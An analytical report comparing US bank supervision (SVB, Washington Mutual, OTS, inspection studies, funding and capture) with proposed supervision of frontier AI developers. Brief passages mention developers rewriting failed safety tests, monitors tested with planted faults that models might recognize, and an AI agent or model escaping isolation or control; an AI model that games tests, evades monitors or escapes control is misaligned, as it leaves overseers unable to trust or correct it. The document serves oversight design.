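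Smaller reforms have a better chance of adoption. The clearer escalation process that GAO proposed could specify who must decide on an examiner's request and by when. Tarullo thinks this would help somewhat, mainly by showing who had failed to act. Publishing more supervisory information would not reveal dangers that supervisors had missed, and it might encourage them to put less in writing.

Some scholars have suggested paying examiners a bonus tied to the market price of the shares and bonds of the bank they examine. But market prices can't reflect problems investors don't know about, and a bank may fail years after the responsible examiner has moved on. At SVB it would also have been hard to decide whose bonus to cut, since several offices shared the decisions.

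The Federal Reserve already has a more ambitious arrangement for the eight US banking groups that matter most to the global financial system. Its committees bring together economists, financial market specialists and examiners assigned to different banks. Examiners can raise a half-formed concern there without asking for a formal decision, which reduces the risk to their careers. But participants told Tarullo that the program had become somewhat rigid. Extending it to thousands of banks would also require far more expert staff than the agencies have.

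This is why Tarullo thinks AI may be the best remedy. The agencies would build their own model and give it banks' financial reports, confidential supervisory files, market data and outside research. The model would look for unusual patterns and flag possible weaknesses. Examiners would have to investigate each flagged weakness and record their conclusion, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. At first the model would only add subjects to the examiners' agenda, and the agencies would give it a larger role only after long experience with it.

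AI could read much more than any team of examiners, and it has no career to protect. A model reviewing SVB's reports might have flagged that the bank changed its assumptions in April 2022 and again in October, each time after its own measures had shown a problem. A superior's recent judgment that the bank was satisfactory would not have kept the model from reporting this. Tarullo concedes that the proposal may seem too convenient and that the change would be slow and difficult.

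SVB's supervisors already had a model that flagged the bank, a memo describing its weak liquidity and a briefing that named it, but they did not do enough about any of these warnings. The most useful part of Tarullo's proposal may therefore be the duty to answer each warning in writing, which the agencies could introduce without AI. Leaders who wanted lighter supervision could also set the AI model to raise fewer warnings, and outsiders might not notice.

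### What the case implies for AI developers

SVB's examiners had more power than METR has at Anthropic. They could demand any record and could have asked the Federal Reserve Board to issue a binding order, yet supervisors still waited too long. The debate over embedded evaluators has rightly focused on what evaluators can see and whether anyone can act on it, but access and authority don't guarantee timely action.

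An AI law should therefore set deadlines for the supervisor as well as for the company. For example, if examiners proposed to downgrade a developer, their superiors could have two weeks to accept or reject the proposal in writing. The superiors could still ask for more evidence, but the examiners' proposed restrictions would apply in the meantime. This would sometimes be unfair to a developer that turned out to be safe, so the restrictions should be narrow and quick to appeal.

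Examiners criticized SVB's risk management in writing four years before the bank failed, but they issued their only formal finding on interest rates less than four months before the failure. An AI supervisor should likewise expect to see weak management before it sees a dangerous result. Most firms with poor ratings do not fail, however, so a poor management rating is best used as a reason to examine the technology more closely. For example, if a developer's executives ignored a complaint from their safety staff about an unmonitored group of AI agents, examiners should find out what those agents had been doing before asking for a better complaints procedure.

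Supervisors should be especially suspicious when a company changes a test it has just failed. A developer whose model exceeded a danger threshold could rewrite the test or raise the threshold, much as SVB changed its assumptions about deposits. The change may be justified, since safety tests are often flawed, but the original result should stand until someone independent has approved the change.

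SVB's old ratings also stayed in place too long. The new team hesitated to contradict ratings that were only a few months old, although the bank had grown enormously since the examinations behind them. At an AI developer, a rating could expire whenever the company began using a substantially more capable model, so that examiners would not have to justify departing from the old rating. The supervisor should also assemble its team before a company reaches the threshold for closer oversight. A developer has to arrange for computing power well before a large training run, so the supervisor could start preparing earlier than the San Francisco Fed did.

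## What studies find that supervision changes

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) shows how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. When an examiner talks a bank out of a dangerous loan, nobody outside hears about it. Tarullo criticizes SVB's supervisors, but he warns against drawing too broad a conclusion about supervision as a whole from the bank failures of 2023.

Comparing large numbers of banks does not by itself show what supervision changes, because examiners pay more attention to troubled banks, which are also more likely to fail. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Examinations became more than twice as frequent and twice as long as banks approached failure. Federal agencies had taken public enforcement action against more than 80% of the banks that failed, compared with about 35% of those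 that survived. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need banks that got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### When banks get more attention, or less

The Federal Reserve's twelve districts provide one such reason. Their boundaries date from 1913, and banks have since grown unevenly across them. In 2014 the largest banking company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. Each regional Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest companies in its district, so a medium-sized company gets more attention in a district with few large ones.

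Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used examiners' time records to confirm that companies ranked roughly in the top five of their district received at least twice as many hours as similar companies elsewhere. The researchers then matched each top-ranked company with two of similar size and business in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked companies had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings varied about 40% less. The gap widened in downturns. The top-ranked companies did not grow more slowly or earn less.

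The result for bad loans is only marginally significant. The study excludes the largest banks because they have no match in another district. The biggest company in the sample had just under $100 billion in assets, about the size at which SVB moved into closer supervision. Failures were too rare to compare, so the study measures risk instead. A region's leading bank may also have advantages, such as unusually loyal customers, that the matching did not account for.

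*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of its 48 supervision staff, 37 quit rather than move, and only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions. Examinations per institution fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

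The researchers compared federally chartered associations in the district with those elsewhere, which faced the same rules:

- Risky property investments rose by an extra 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by about 7 points by the end of 1985.
- The associations grew 15% to 21% more than the others.
- Their reported capital ratios went up slightly, but only because of accounting devices. Without these, capital fell by about 1% of assets.

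The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent staff for an intensive round of examinations.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, where oil mattered little. This counts against the obvious rival explanation, which is that Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. The pattern did not appear at similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors. This is probably the best evidence that supervision restrains risk, because supervision changed for reasons that had little to do with the lenders.

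Kandrac and Schlusche also estimate that the move led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is less secure because it comes from a model of failures in other districts. The setting was also extreme. Congress had just let these lenders into unfamiliar businesses, and their average net worth was falling toward 3.5% of assets. The study shows what happened when supervision nearly disappeared, so it provides little evidence about the value of adding one more examiner to a working team.

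### What inspectors uncover

Bank inspections in Italy come close to a random experiment. Each year the Bank of Italy screens the country's small mutual banks and uses software to rank those that need a closer look. Inspectors then make unannounced visits to as many of these banks as staffing allows. From 2010 to 2017, they inspected about 77 of the 143 eligible banks in an average year. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) compared the inspected banks with the eligible banks that inspectors did not visit.

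After an inspection, banks' stock of loans classified as bad rose by about 3.6%, all within the first quarter. Loans do not go bad that quickly, so the banks had presumably been hiding the losses. Total lending fell by about 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover. Banks cut lending only to struggling borrowers and lent more to healthier firms. In provinces where inspected banks did more of the lending, employment dropped at first as weak firms closed, then rose after two years.

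The researchers could not see the confidential rule for selecting banks to inspect. Supervisors also added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a tip. Inspected and uninspected banks looked similar before the inspections, which makes a hidden bias less likely. The findings apply to small local lenders that had already failed a first screening.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, studies two rounds of inspections of Portugal's eight largest banking groups, in 2012 and 2013, during the country's international rescue program. It compares how inspected and uninspected banks treated the same firm, focusing on "zombies", firms that owe more than they own and that banks keep alive with new loans to avoid admitting a loss. After the 2013 round, an inspected bank was 3.7 percentage points less likely to lend more to a zombie in a given quarter, a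 fall of about a fifth from the usual rate of 18%.

The inspections were expensive by supervisory standards, taking 347 people and 153,000 hours at a cost of perhaps €10 million. But they covered €92 billion of loans, and supervisors required banks to recognize almost €2 billion of additional losses across the two rounds. The study's main weakness is that supervisors chose the banks by size during a single crisis. The result held when the researchers compared only the smallest inspected banks with the largest uninspected ones.

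*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, a European Central Bank working paper by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (June 2026), compares on-site inspections with desk reviews at large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. Banks set aside more money against bad property loans after both, but the increase lasted at least eight quarters after an inspection and faded within two quarters after a desk review. The paper reports these results as associations because supervisors had picked banks they were worried about. Inspectors can also order a bank to set money aside, so part of the increase may come from banks following those orders.

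### The cost to lending

Strict supervision can produce more bank failures. State examiners and stricter federal examiners alternated on a fixed rotation, which determined which banks were due for a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to compare banks and found that those assigned to federal examiners were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail. The overall failure rate was 3.4%.

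The stricter examiners made banks admit losses and stop paying dividends, and closed banks that could not be saved about a year sooner, though judging supervisors by the number of failures would make them look worse. When these banks failed, the cost to the deposit insurance fund was lower by about 9% of their assets, compared with an average cost of 23%. Some of that saving may have come from closing banks that were in better shape to begin with.

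The stricter examinations also slowed lending growth in every category, including business loans that had defaulted relatively rarely, so some sound borrowers probably went without credit. The banks cut staff and branches as well. These were mostly small banks that had been in good standing before the crisis, and the effect might be different at a large bank or in a calmer year.

Hirtle and colleagues found no such drawback, perhaps because most of the 24 years in their data were calm. In a crisis, a bank that admits a loss uses up capital it may not be able to replace, so it has to lend less. Granja and Leuz, whose 2024 study Correia and colleagues cite, even found that lending increased after banks moved from a US supervisor that Congress had abolished to stricter ones, because the new supervisors made them correct poor management. Supervision therefore seems to reduce growth only a little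 in ordinary times but more in a crisis, when borrowers are least able to withstand it.

### Information or threat

Supervision could work by uncovering problems or by making banks afraid of what an examiner might do. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, 2026), a summary of a February 2026 research conference, likewise distinguishes producing information from discipline. The distinction matters in designing a supervisor because a credible threat could improve the behavior of firms that examiners never visit.

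The most direct test comes from Portugal, where the 2012 inspections covered only construction, real estate and closely linked businesses. If the inspections had frightened banks in general, lending to zombie firms should have fallen in other sectors too, but it did not. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, studies cases in Brazil where the central bank's software had prompted supervisors to act. Banks then revealed inconsistencies in the risks they had reported and tightened credit to weaker borrowers, which also fits the information account.

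The Dallas move fits the other account better, since lenders took more risks once the supervisors had gone. But the added risk could also have arisen because nobody was there to order corrections. In Italy, supervision may have worked in yet another way, because after an inspection directors became more likely to leave and banks hired more control staff. These changes are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring governance, though new directors are not necessarily better than the ones they replace.

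None of the studies can show whether supervision prevents a system-wide crisis, because comparing banks with one another does not reveal a danger that all of them share. Many of the researchers worked for the institutions whose supervision they were studying, often because only insiders could use the confidential records. They still reported unwelcome results, such as the fall in credit, but outsiders cannot easily repeat their work.

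### What an AI supervisor could measure

The banking studies give some reason to expect that AI developers would also take more risks without supervision, and that outsiders would find problems missing from the companies' own reports. The size of the effects in banking can't be used to estimate the size of the effects in AI. Researchers could detect a 25% difference in bad loans because thousands of borrowers default every year at hundreds of similar banks. They can't make a similar comparison among AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they have no record of catastrophes.

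Suppose there are six developers and supervision halves each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 55% with supervision and 30% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that supervision worked, even though it had halved the risk.

A supervisor would have to measure things that happen more often:

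| Measure | What it would indicate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems missing from the company's risk report | Whether the company's own account is reliable | Weak examiners find fewer problems |
| Time to fix a finding, and whether the repair passes a later test | Whether the company acts on warnings | Examiners may write easier findings |
| Incidents per million hours of agent activity | Whether deployment is getting safer as it grows | Better monitoring records more incidents |
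| Share of planted faults that monitors catch | Whether the company would notice a real one | Staff or models may recognize the drill |

The first measure corresponds to the hidden loan losses in Italy and could be available after a single examination. Incident rates are harder to interpret. If a developer had 40 incidents in 10 million agent-hours one year and 60 in 30 million the next, the rate would have halved even though the count had risen. But supervision might also improve the monitors, which could raise the recorded rate even as the company became safer.

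Planted faults would help separate changes in the number of incidents from changes in how many are detected. Suppose the recorded rate stays at four incidents per million hours while the share of planted faults that monitors catch rises from 50% to 80%. If real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones, the true rate has fallen from about eight per million hours to about five.

A more serious difficulty is that small AI incidents may have little to do with catastrophes. Fewer bad loans leave a bank with more capital and so make it safer, but no similar calculation links an agent that deletes the wrong file to a model that escapes its developer's control. The supervisor should therefore give the most weight to incidents that resemble an early stage of a catastrophe, such as an agent reaching a system it was supposed to be isolated from.

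A supervisor could run a proper experiment even with few developers, because each one runs many projects. It could always inspect the most dangerous projects and choose among the rest at random, much as Italy's inspectors reach only some of the eligible banks. If only the inspected projects improved, as happened with inspected sectors in Portugal, the supervisor would know that it had to inspect more projects. If the others improved too, the comparison would understate the effect of inspection, so the supervisor should also start inspections at different companies on different dates.

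It would need to start collecting these figures before the first inspection. Kandrac and Schlusche could measure the effect of the Dallas move only because the savings and loans had already been filing regular financial reports for almost two years.

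## Who pays the supervisor, and the risk of capture

Most bank supervisors pay their staff with fees charged to banks, so they don't have to argue with legislators over their budgets every year. The fees also give supervisors a reason to please the banks that pay the most, especially where a bank can choose its supervisor.

### Where the money comes from

The OCC receives no money from Congress. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, about 94% of its funding comes from fees it charges banks twice a year, and most of the rest is interest on its savings. It expects to spend $1.20 billion and employ 2,767 people in the 2026 fiscal year. In 2025 it spent $7.14 for every $100,000 of bank assets it supervised, which works out to about $7 million for a bank with $100 billion in assets.

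Banks in poor condition pay more because they take up more of the examiners' time. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* raises the bill by 50% for a bank with a composite rating of 3 and doubles it for a bank rated 4 or 5.

The Federal Reserve pays for supervision mostly from the interest on bonds it owns. It must also charge holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets for the cost of supervising them, but it passes that money to the Treasury, so its budget would not shrink if a large firm left. The European Central Bank charges the banks it oversees more than €600 million a year, and each bank's share depends on its size and risk. A large euro-area bank can't avoid the fee by choosing another supervisor in its home country.

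Congress sets some other financial regulators' budgets every year. It gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, $365 million in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2025. The OCC's spending rose by about 8% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025.

A company can also use the yearly budget against its supervisor. Until 2008, the office that supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected fees from them but needed Congress's permission to spend the money. According to a later report by the office, Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried in 2004 to get Congress to withhold part of the office's budget until it had a new director. Congress has since given the job to an agency that does not need such permission.

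Fees also let a supervisor pay its staff better. The OCC sets its own pay scale, and its 2026 budget averages about $196,000 in pay per employee before benefits. It had also built up reserves of $1.77 billion by September 2025, enough for almost 18 months of spending. It could lose a large bank's fees without cutting staff at once, although reserves of that size suggest that nobody was pressing it to economize.

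The OCC is cutting most of its fee rates by 25% in 2027, partly to slow the growth of this surplus. It had already cut them by 22% to 30% in September 2025 (OCC, 2025). The OCC says the new cut also supports its efforts to attract new entrants to the national banking system. Lower fees do not make a supervisor lenient, but they show that the OCC still competes for banks, which can choose a state charter and a different federal supervisor instead.

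### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, and depended on their fees. The largest, Washington Mutual, paid it at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. That was 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue.

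Carl Levin, who led a Senate investigation of the financial crisis, described what the agency did for that money in the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Between 2003 and 2008, high-risk loans grew from a third of Washington Mutual's home lending to three-quarters. OTS examiners criticized the bank's lending standards every year from 2004. In 2004 they also noticed that it paid loan officers for speed and volume, not loan quality. The agency closed that finding when the bank promised to change, discovered in 2005 that it had not, and asked it again to change. The bank still had not fixed the problem in 2008.

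The OTS took its first formal enforcement action against the bank on September 7, 2008, and closed it 18 days later. In 2005 the agency's lead examiner at the bank had written that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the bank had not yet lost much money, although under the agency's handbook examiners did not need to wait for losses. In 2007 the agency's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email to staff.

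The FDIC had more reason than the OTS to be strict with Washington Mutual, because it would have to pay insured depositors if the bank failed, while the OTS would lose only the bank's fees. The FDIC pushed harder, but the OTS refused to let it review loan files, denied its examiner access to data and for months would not assign the examiner a desk at the bank. A week before the bank was closed, the FDIC lowered its own rating of the bank to 4, and the OTS reluctantly did the same that day.

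Other companies moved to the OTS by choice. In November 2006, the mortgage lender Countrywide announced that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to OTS supervision. It said it wanted a single supervisor that focused on housing. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that outsiders saw other reasons. The OTS had a stronger legal claim to override state laws, and people in the industry expected it to apply new guidelines on risky mortgages with more restraint. The agency also had reason to welcome Countrywide, since Citigroup and Capital One had both decided that year to move large businesses out of its supervision.

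A former Countrywide executive later said the company had expected the OTS to be "more lenient", according to ProPublica. For example, other regulators barred large banks' loan officers from helping to choose home appraisers, and the executive said the OTS had promoted its looser reading of that restriction. The OTS also supervised the insurer AIG, because AIG had bought a small savings and loan. The OTS official responsible for AIG later admitted missing the possible impact of the derivatives that caused the company's collapse.

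Some officials had considered this kind of competition healthy. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that a bank's freedom to change supervisors protected it from arbitrary or overly rigid ones. He had a point, because a supervisor with no competitors can overcharge or make pointless demands. But a bank can just as easily threaten to leave over a reasonable demand, and the people who would suffer from its failure have no say in which supervisor it chooses.

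A 2010 law abolished the OTS and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Fees probably explain only part of the OTS's leniency, since its leaders also believed in deregulation. ProPublica reproduces a 2003 photograph of an earlier director holding a chainsaw beside bank lobbyists. The Federal Reserve did not depend on Silicon Valley Bank for funding, yet it also spent years issuing findings about the bank without forcing it to change, so independent funding removes only one reason for leniency.

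### Sympathy from daily contact

Examiners who spend years with the same bankers may come to see the business as the bankers do. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had not worked better before the financial crisis. After interviewing about two dozen people, Beim's team reported that staff were afraid to speak up, that the search for consensus weakened their conclusions, and that examiners deferred too much to banks. One employee said they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting work.

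The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", yet the supervisors raised the matter only mildly when they met the firm.

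The New York Fed denied the allegations and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether the supervisors had been too soft. The recordings cover one team over a few months, and Segarra chose what to record, but they are unusually direct evidence because outsiders almost never hear examiners deciding how hard to press a bank. They can't show why the examiners held back. If raising an unwelcome concern is bad for an examiner's career, as Tarullo says, examiners would be just as timid in meetings without any sympathy for the bank.

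### Jobs at the banks

A bank can also influence examiners as a possible future employer. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that from 2015 through 2017, 86 OCC employees left for a bank, a savings association or one of their parent companies, about a seventh of all departures other than retirements. Fifty-nine of the 86 had learned of the job through personal connections or because someone at the bank approached them.

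The prospect of a job at a bank could make examiners lenient toward banks they hope to join. It could also make them stricter, since a bank may want to hire someone who understands demanding rules and has a reputation for applying them. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for the industry when enforcement was intense. This fits the second account better, because if banks could win leniency with job offers, enforcement should be weaker when more regulators are leaving for the industry.

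Former regulators may also make their new employers safer. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) that financial firms' measured risk fell in the quarters after they hired a former regulator. The hire was not necessarily the cause, because a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might be more likely to make one. The result is also weak evidence of how the regulator had treated the firm before taking the job.

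Other studies are less reassuring. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, found that salaries at regulatory agencies bunched just below the level above which some restrictions on federal employees' later work apply. This suggests that some officials gave up pay to keep their options open. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A patent examiner makes many similar decisions alone, which makes favoritism easier to practice and to measure than on a bank examination team. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a similar effect among state bank examiners and did not find one.

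On this evidence, a ban on moving between banks and their supervisors would probably do more harm than good. It would keep out people who know the business, and researchers have not shown that bank examiners commonly go easy on banks in return for jobs. But the research can draw only on examination records, which don't show the questions an examiner chose not to ask.

### Safeguards and how well they work

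Supervisors usually combine several protections:

- *Rotation* moves examiners to another bank before they become too close to the first.
- *Cooling-off periods* delay a move to a bank the examiner supervised, or stop former officials from lobbying their old agency.
- *Horizontal examinations* make it easier to notice that one team is treating its bank more gently than others.
- *Peer review* lets people outside the team, or outside the agency, check its work.

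The OCC has all of these in some form, but GAO found gaps. The examiner in charge of a large bank must move every five years. A team leader can stay for ten years and then take a different job supervising the same bank for another ten. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised, but this rule does not cover the ordinary examiners under them.

When an examiner leaves for a bank they examined, a colleague is supposed to check their recent work for signs of favoritism. The OCC did 16 of these reviews in three years, and one led to a referral for investigation. It skipped three other cases in which the employee had worked on matters involving the new employer within the past year. Sixteen reviews are too few to show whether favoritism is rare or the reviewers are bad at finding it.

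The OCC said it had "no appetite" for capture, but it tracked the risk with only two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated. Examination teams also had to delete drafts of important documents, which made it hard to see whether a superior had removed a criticism. GAO reviewed the OCC's policies and did not try to establish whether any examiner had been captured.

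The OCC at first rejected five of GAO's nine recommendations and accepted only one outright. According to GAO, the OCC has since carried out seven. For example, examiners must now record why they dropped a proposed finding. The agency still has not arranged to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns staff to a bank. The Federal Reserve's scheduling software runs that check automatically.

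Agencies also give up inconvenient safeguards. In 2017, the OCC's new head canceled a plan to move examiners out of large banks' offices, calling it impractical (American Banker, *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*). In 2024, GAO found that the FDIC did not require the case managers who oversee large banks' examinations to rotate (American Banker, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*).

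The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. A new supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank soon found liquidity problems after the old team had called the bank satisfactory, which supports rotation. In 2013, outside peer reviewers questioned the OCC's stated goal of helping national banks compete, and the agency rewrote the statement in response. However, its latest budget document again lists keeping banks "competitive and profitable" among the purposes for which Congress created it.

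### Three ways to pay for AI supervision

Developers could pay their evaluators directly, pay into a common fund that someone else uses to pay evaluators, or pay a compulsory levy. Today's evaluators mostly rely on direct payment or donations. Anthropic is funding Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the companies that signed the White House Accord will hire their own auditors. METR relies on donations. Taxpayers fund the government testers at CAISI.

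*Who Can Say No?* asks whether outside checkers are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it". Accenture is paid by the developer it checks. METR is not, but it needs Anthropic's permission to continue. A developer that can choose and replace its evaluator has the same freedom that Countrywide used to switch supervisors, and it does not need to change its charter to do so.

A common fund would break the link between a developer and its evaluator, provided an independent body chose who examined whom. If contributions were voluntary, though, a company unhappy with its evaluator could stop paying. A levy set by law avoids this. New York's AI office will belong to a department that already charges the firms it supervises.

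Suppose a supervisor assigns 20 examiners to each of five developers. The OCC's 2026 budget comes to about $435,000 per employee, including offices, computers and support staff. But AI engineers cost more than bank examiners. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts their annual compensation at roughly $1 million. The second column below assumes that half the examiners earn that much and that other costs stay the same. The revenue figures are illustrative, except for $500 million, above which California's law imposes heavier duties.

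| | All paid like OCC staff | Half paid $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per developer | $8.7 million | $16.7 million |
| Yearly cost for all five | $43.5 million | $84 million |
| Share of revenue for a developer earning $500 million | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion | 0.09% | 0.17% |

The levy would be trivial for a large developer and noticeable for one that had just crossed the threshold. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the smaller company, but it would make the supervisor depend heavily on the largest. A developer with half the industry's revenue would pay half the supervisor's budget. Even if five developers paid equal shares, each would pay 20%, more than Washington Mutual's share of the OTS budget.

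An AI supervisor would therefore need protections that the OTS lacked. The law should fix the levy for several years, give developers no alternative supervisor, and let the agency build up reserves. A reserve equal to one year's spending would cost the five developers a one-time $84 million. It would let the agency keep its staff if a developer failed or refused to pay while challenging the levy in court.

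Thomas would spread the cost further by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to everyone who uses AI. A law would set minimum and maximum rates so that nobody could underfund the supervisor or let it grow without limit. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A levy of 0.1% on those agreements would eventually raise up to $517 million, about six times the yearly cost of the 100 examiners. But some of the largest suppliers, including Google and Amazon, also build advanced models or own part of a developer, so the supervisor would still depend partly on the companies it examined.

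### Hiring people who have worked for a developer

A levy does not help if the law forbids the supervisor to pay competitive salaries. Thomas observes that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million, and argues that a private body supervised by the government could pay that much. Like FINRA, it would have industry members on its board, though independent members would outnumber them. Thomas would also require new independent members to win majority support from the industry's representatives. This might produce members whom developers respect, but it would also let developers block the critics they fear most.

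If Congress made an exception, a government agency could narrow the pay gap by paying a few specialists market rates. Some engineers would also accept less to do work they thought important, as METR's staff presumably do. But if the agency could hire only people developers did not want, its examiners would struggle to challenge the developers' engineers.

Most people with the experience to examine frontier AI developers have worked for one or could easily get a job at one. The OCC bars a new examiner from examining a former employer for two years, and an AI supervisor could do the same if it had a shared pool of specialists. If the pool had 50 engineers, ten from each of five developers, 40 of them could still examine any given developer.

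Those 40 would all have worked for the company's competitors, and some might still own shares in them. An examiner who did could profit from delaying the company's model, so a ban on owning shares only in the company being examined would not be enough. The OCC generally forbids its staff to own shares in any commercial bank. An AI supervisor should likewise make recruits give up shares in every developer, but employees of private companies often can't sell when they like. The supervisor might have to keep such recruits away from important decisions, and let an independent trustee hold their shares, until the shares were sold.

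The five-year rotation used for bank examiners would be too slow for an industry that can release a new model every few months, but replacing a whole team at once would lose what it had learned. If four of the 20 examiners at each developer rotated out every six months, the whole team would turn over in two and a half years.

A year's ban on joining a company they had examined would also be harder on engineers than on bank examiners, because engineers' knowledge goes out of date faster. The supervisor could pay them during that year. If 10 of the 100 examiners left each year, half of them engineers, full pay for all 10 would cost about $6 million, or 7% of the budget. That seems a reasonable price for removing the most obvious reason to go easy on a future employer, although an examiner who expects to earn several times as much afterward may be willing to wait a year.

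## How politics changes the strictness of supervision

In the United States, how strictly agencies supervise banks depends heavily on who leads them, even when a levy fixed by law keeps their budgets out of the yearly fight over federal spending. Since 2008 the same agencies have tightened supervision, relaxed it, begun to tighten it again and then relaxed it much further.

### From the 2008 crisis to the 2023 failures

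Congress responded to the financial crisis with a 2010 law that required stress tests and stricter standards for banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2013, the Federal Reserve also dropped "observations", examiners' non-binding way of pointing out a weakness, and MRAs became their main tool. Former officials told Schroeder, a Reuters reporter, that the crisis had shown that lenders mostly ignored observations.

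Tarullo led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work from 2009 to early 2017. Later that year President Trump gave the job to Randal Quarles, who wanted lighter and more predictable supervision. The 2018 law that let the Federal Reserve relax its rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size passed with votes from both parties. The agencies also declared in 2018 that their guidance does not legally bind banks, and Tarullo notes that they wrote this into regulations in 2021. In a January 2020 speech, Quarles proposed bringing back observations and limiting MRAs to violations of law and material threats to a bank's soundness. The Federal Reserve did both after Trump returned to office.

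The bank failures of 2023 came in between. Regulators began stepping up supervision later that year, according to Anand and Nguyen, also of Reuters. Michael Barr, a Biden appointee, was then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. He gave up that post in February 2025, more than a year early, saying that a dispute over it could distract the Federal Reserve. He stayed on as a governor. In March, Trump named Michelle Bowman to replace him as vice chair, according to Fortune (2025).

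### What has changed since 2025

Bowman's main changes came in a three-page memo to staff, Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. It told examiners not to assume that past practices should continue, and gave these instructions among others:

- Concentrate on "material financial risks", and don't give excessive attention to procedures and paperwork that pose no such risk.
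- Rely on another agency's examination of a bank unless that is impossible.
- If a bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating, accept their conclusion that the bank has fixed a problem.
- Hold horizontal examinations of large banks only when a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.
- Don't make banks place assets with the Federal Reserve in advance as a condition of borrowing against them later.

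Six months later, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) softened parts of this. Examiners may now do their own examination when relying on another agency is not "reasonably possible", and they should assess the auditors' work before accepting it. But the update also limited enforcement actions over unsafe practices to cases with an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. A bank that finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts fixing it will normally receive only an observation. The update also encourages banks to report examiners who don't follow the principles.

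All three federal agencies have stopped examining banks for reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity will cost a bank customers or funding. According to Reuters' *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026), banks complained that this category let examiners criticize them on subjective grounds. Trump complained that banks used reputational risk as an excuse to refuse services to conservatives, which the banks deny. The change makes it harder for officials of either party to push banks into dropping customers the officials dislike. It should do little harm if examiners still watch for withdrawals, since bad publicity endangers a bank mainly by frightening its depositors.

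Bowman also announced a plan to cut supervision and regulation staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington by about 30%, from almost 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. Most Federal Reserve examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the plan does not remove 30% of examiners, but it does remove people who set policy and compare banks across regions. Elsewhere, Anand and Nguyen's sources said that layoffs and a government hiring freeze had in some cases forced regulators to cut back examinations.

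The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* gives the number of MRAs and MRIAs still open at the end of 2025:

| Firms the Federal Reserve supervises | Number of firms | Open findings | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight largest and most complex US banking groups | 8 | 121 | 15 |
| Other US firms with at least $100 billion in assets | 16 | 162 | 10 |
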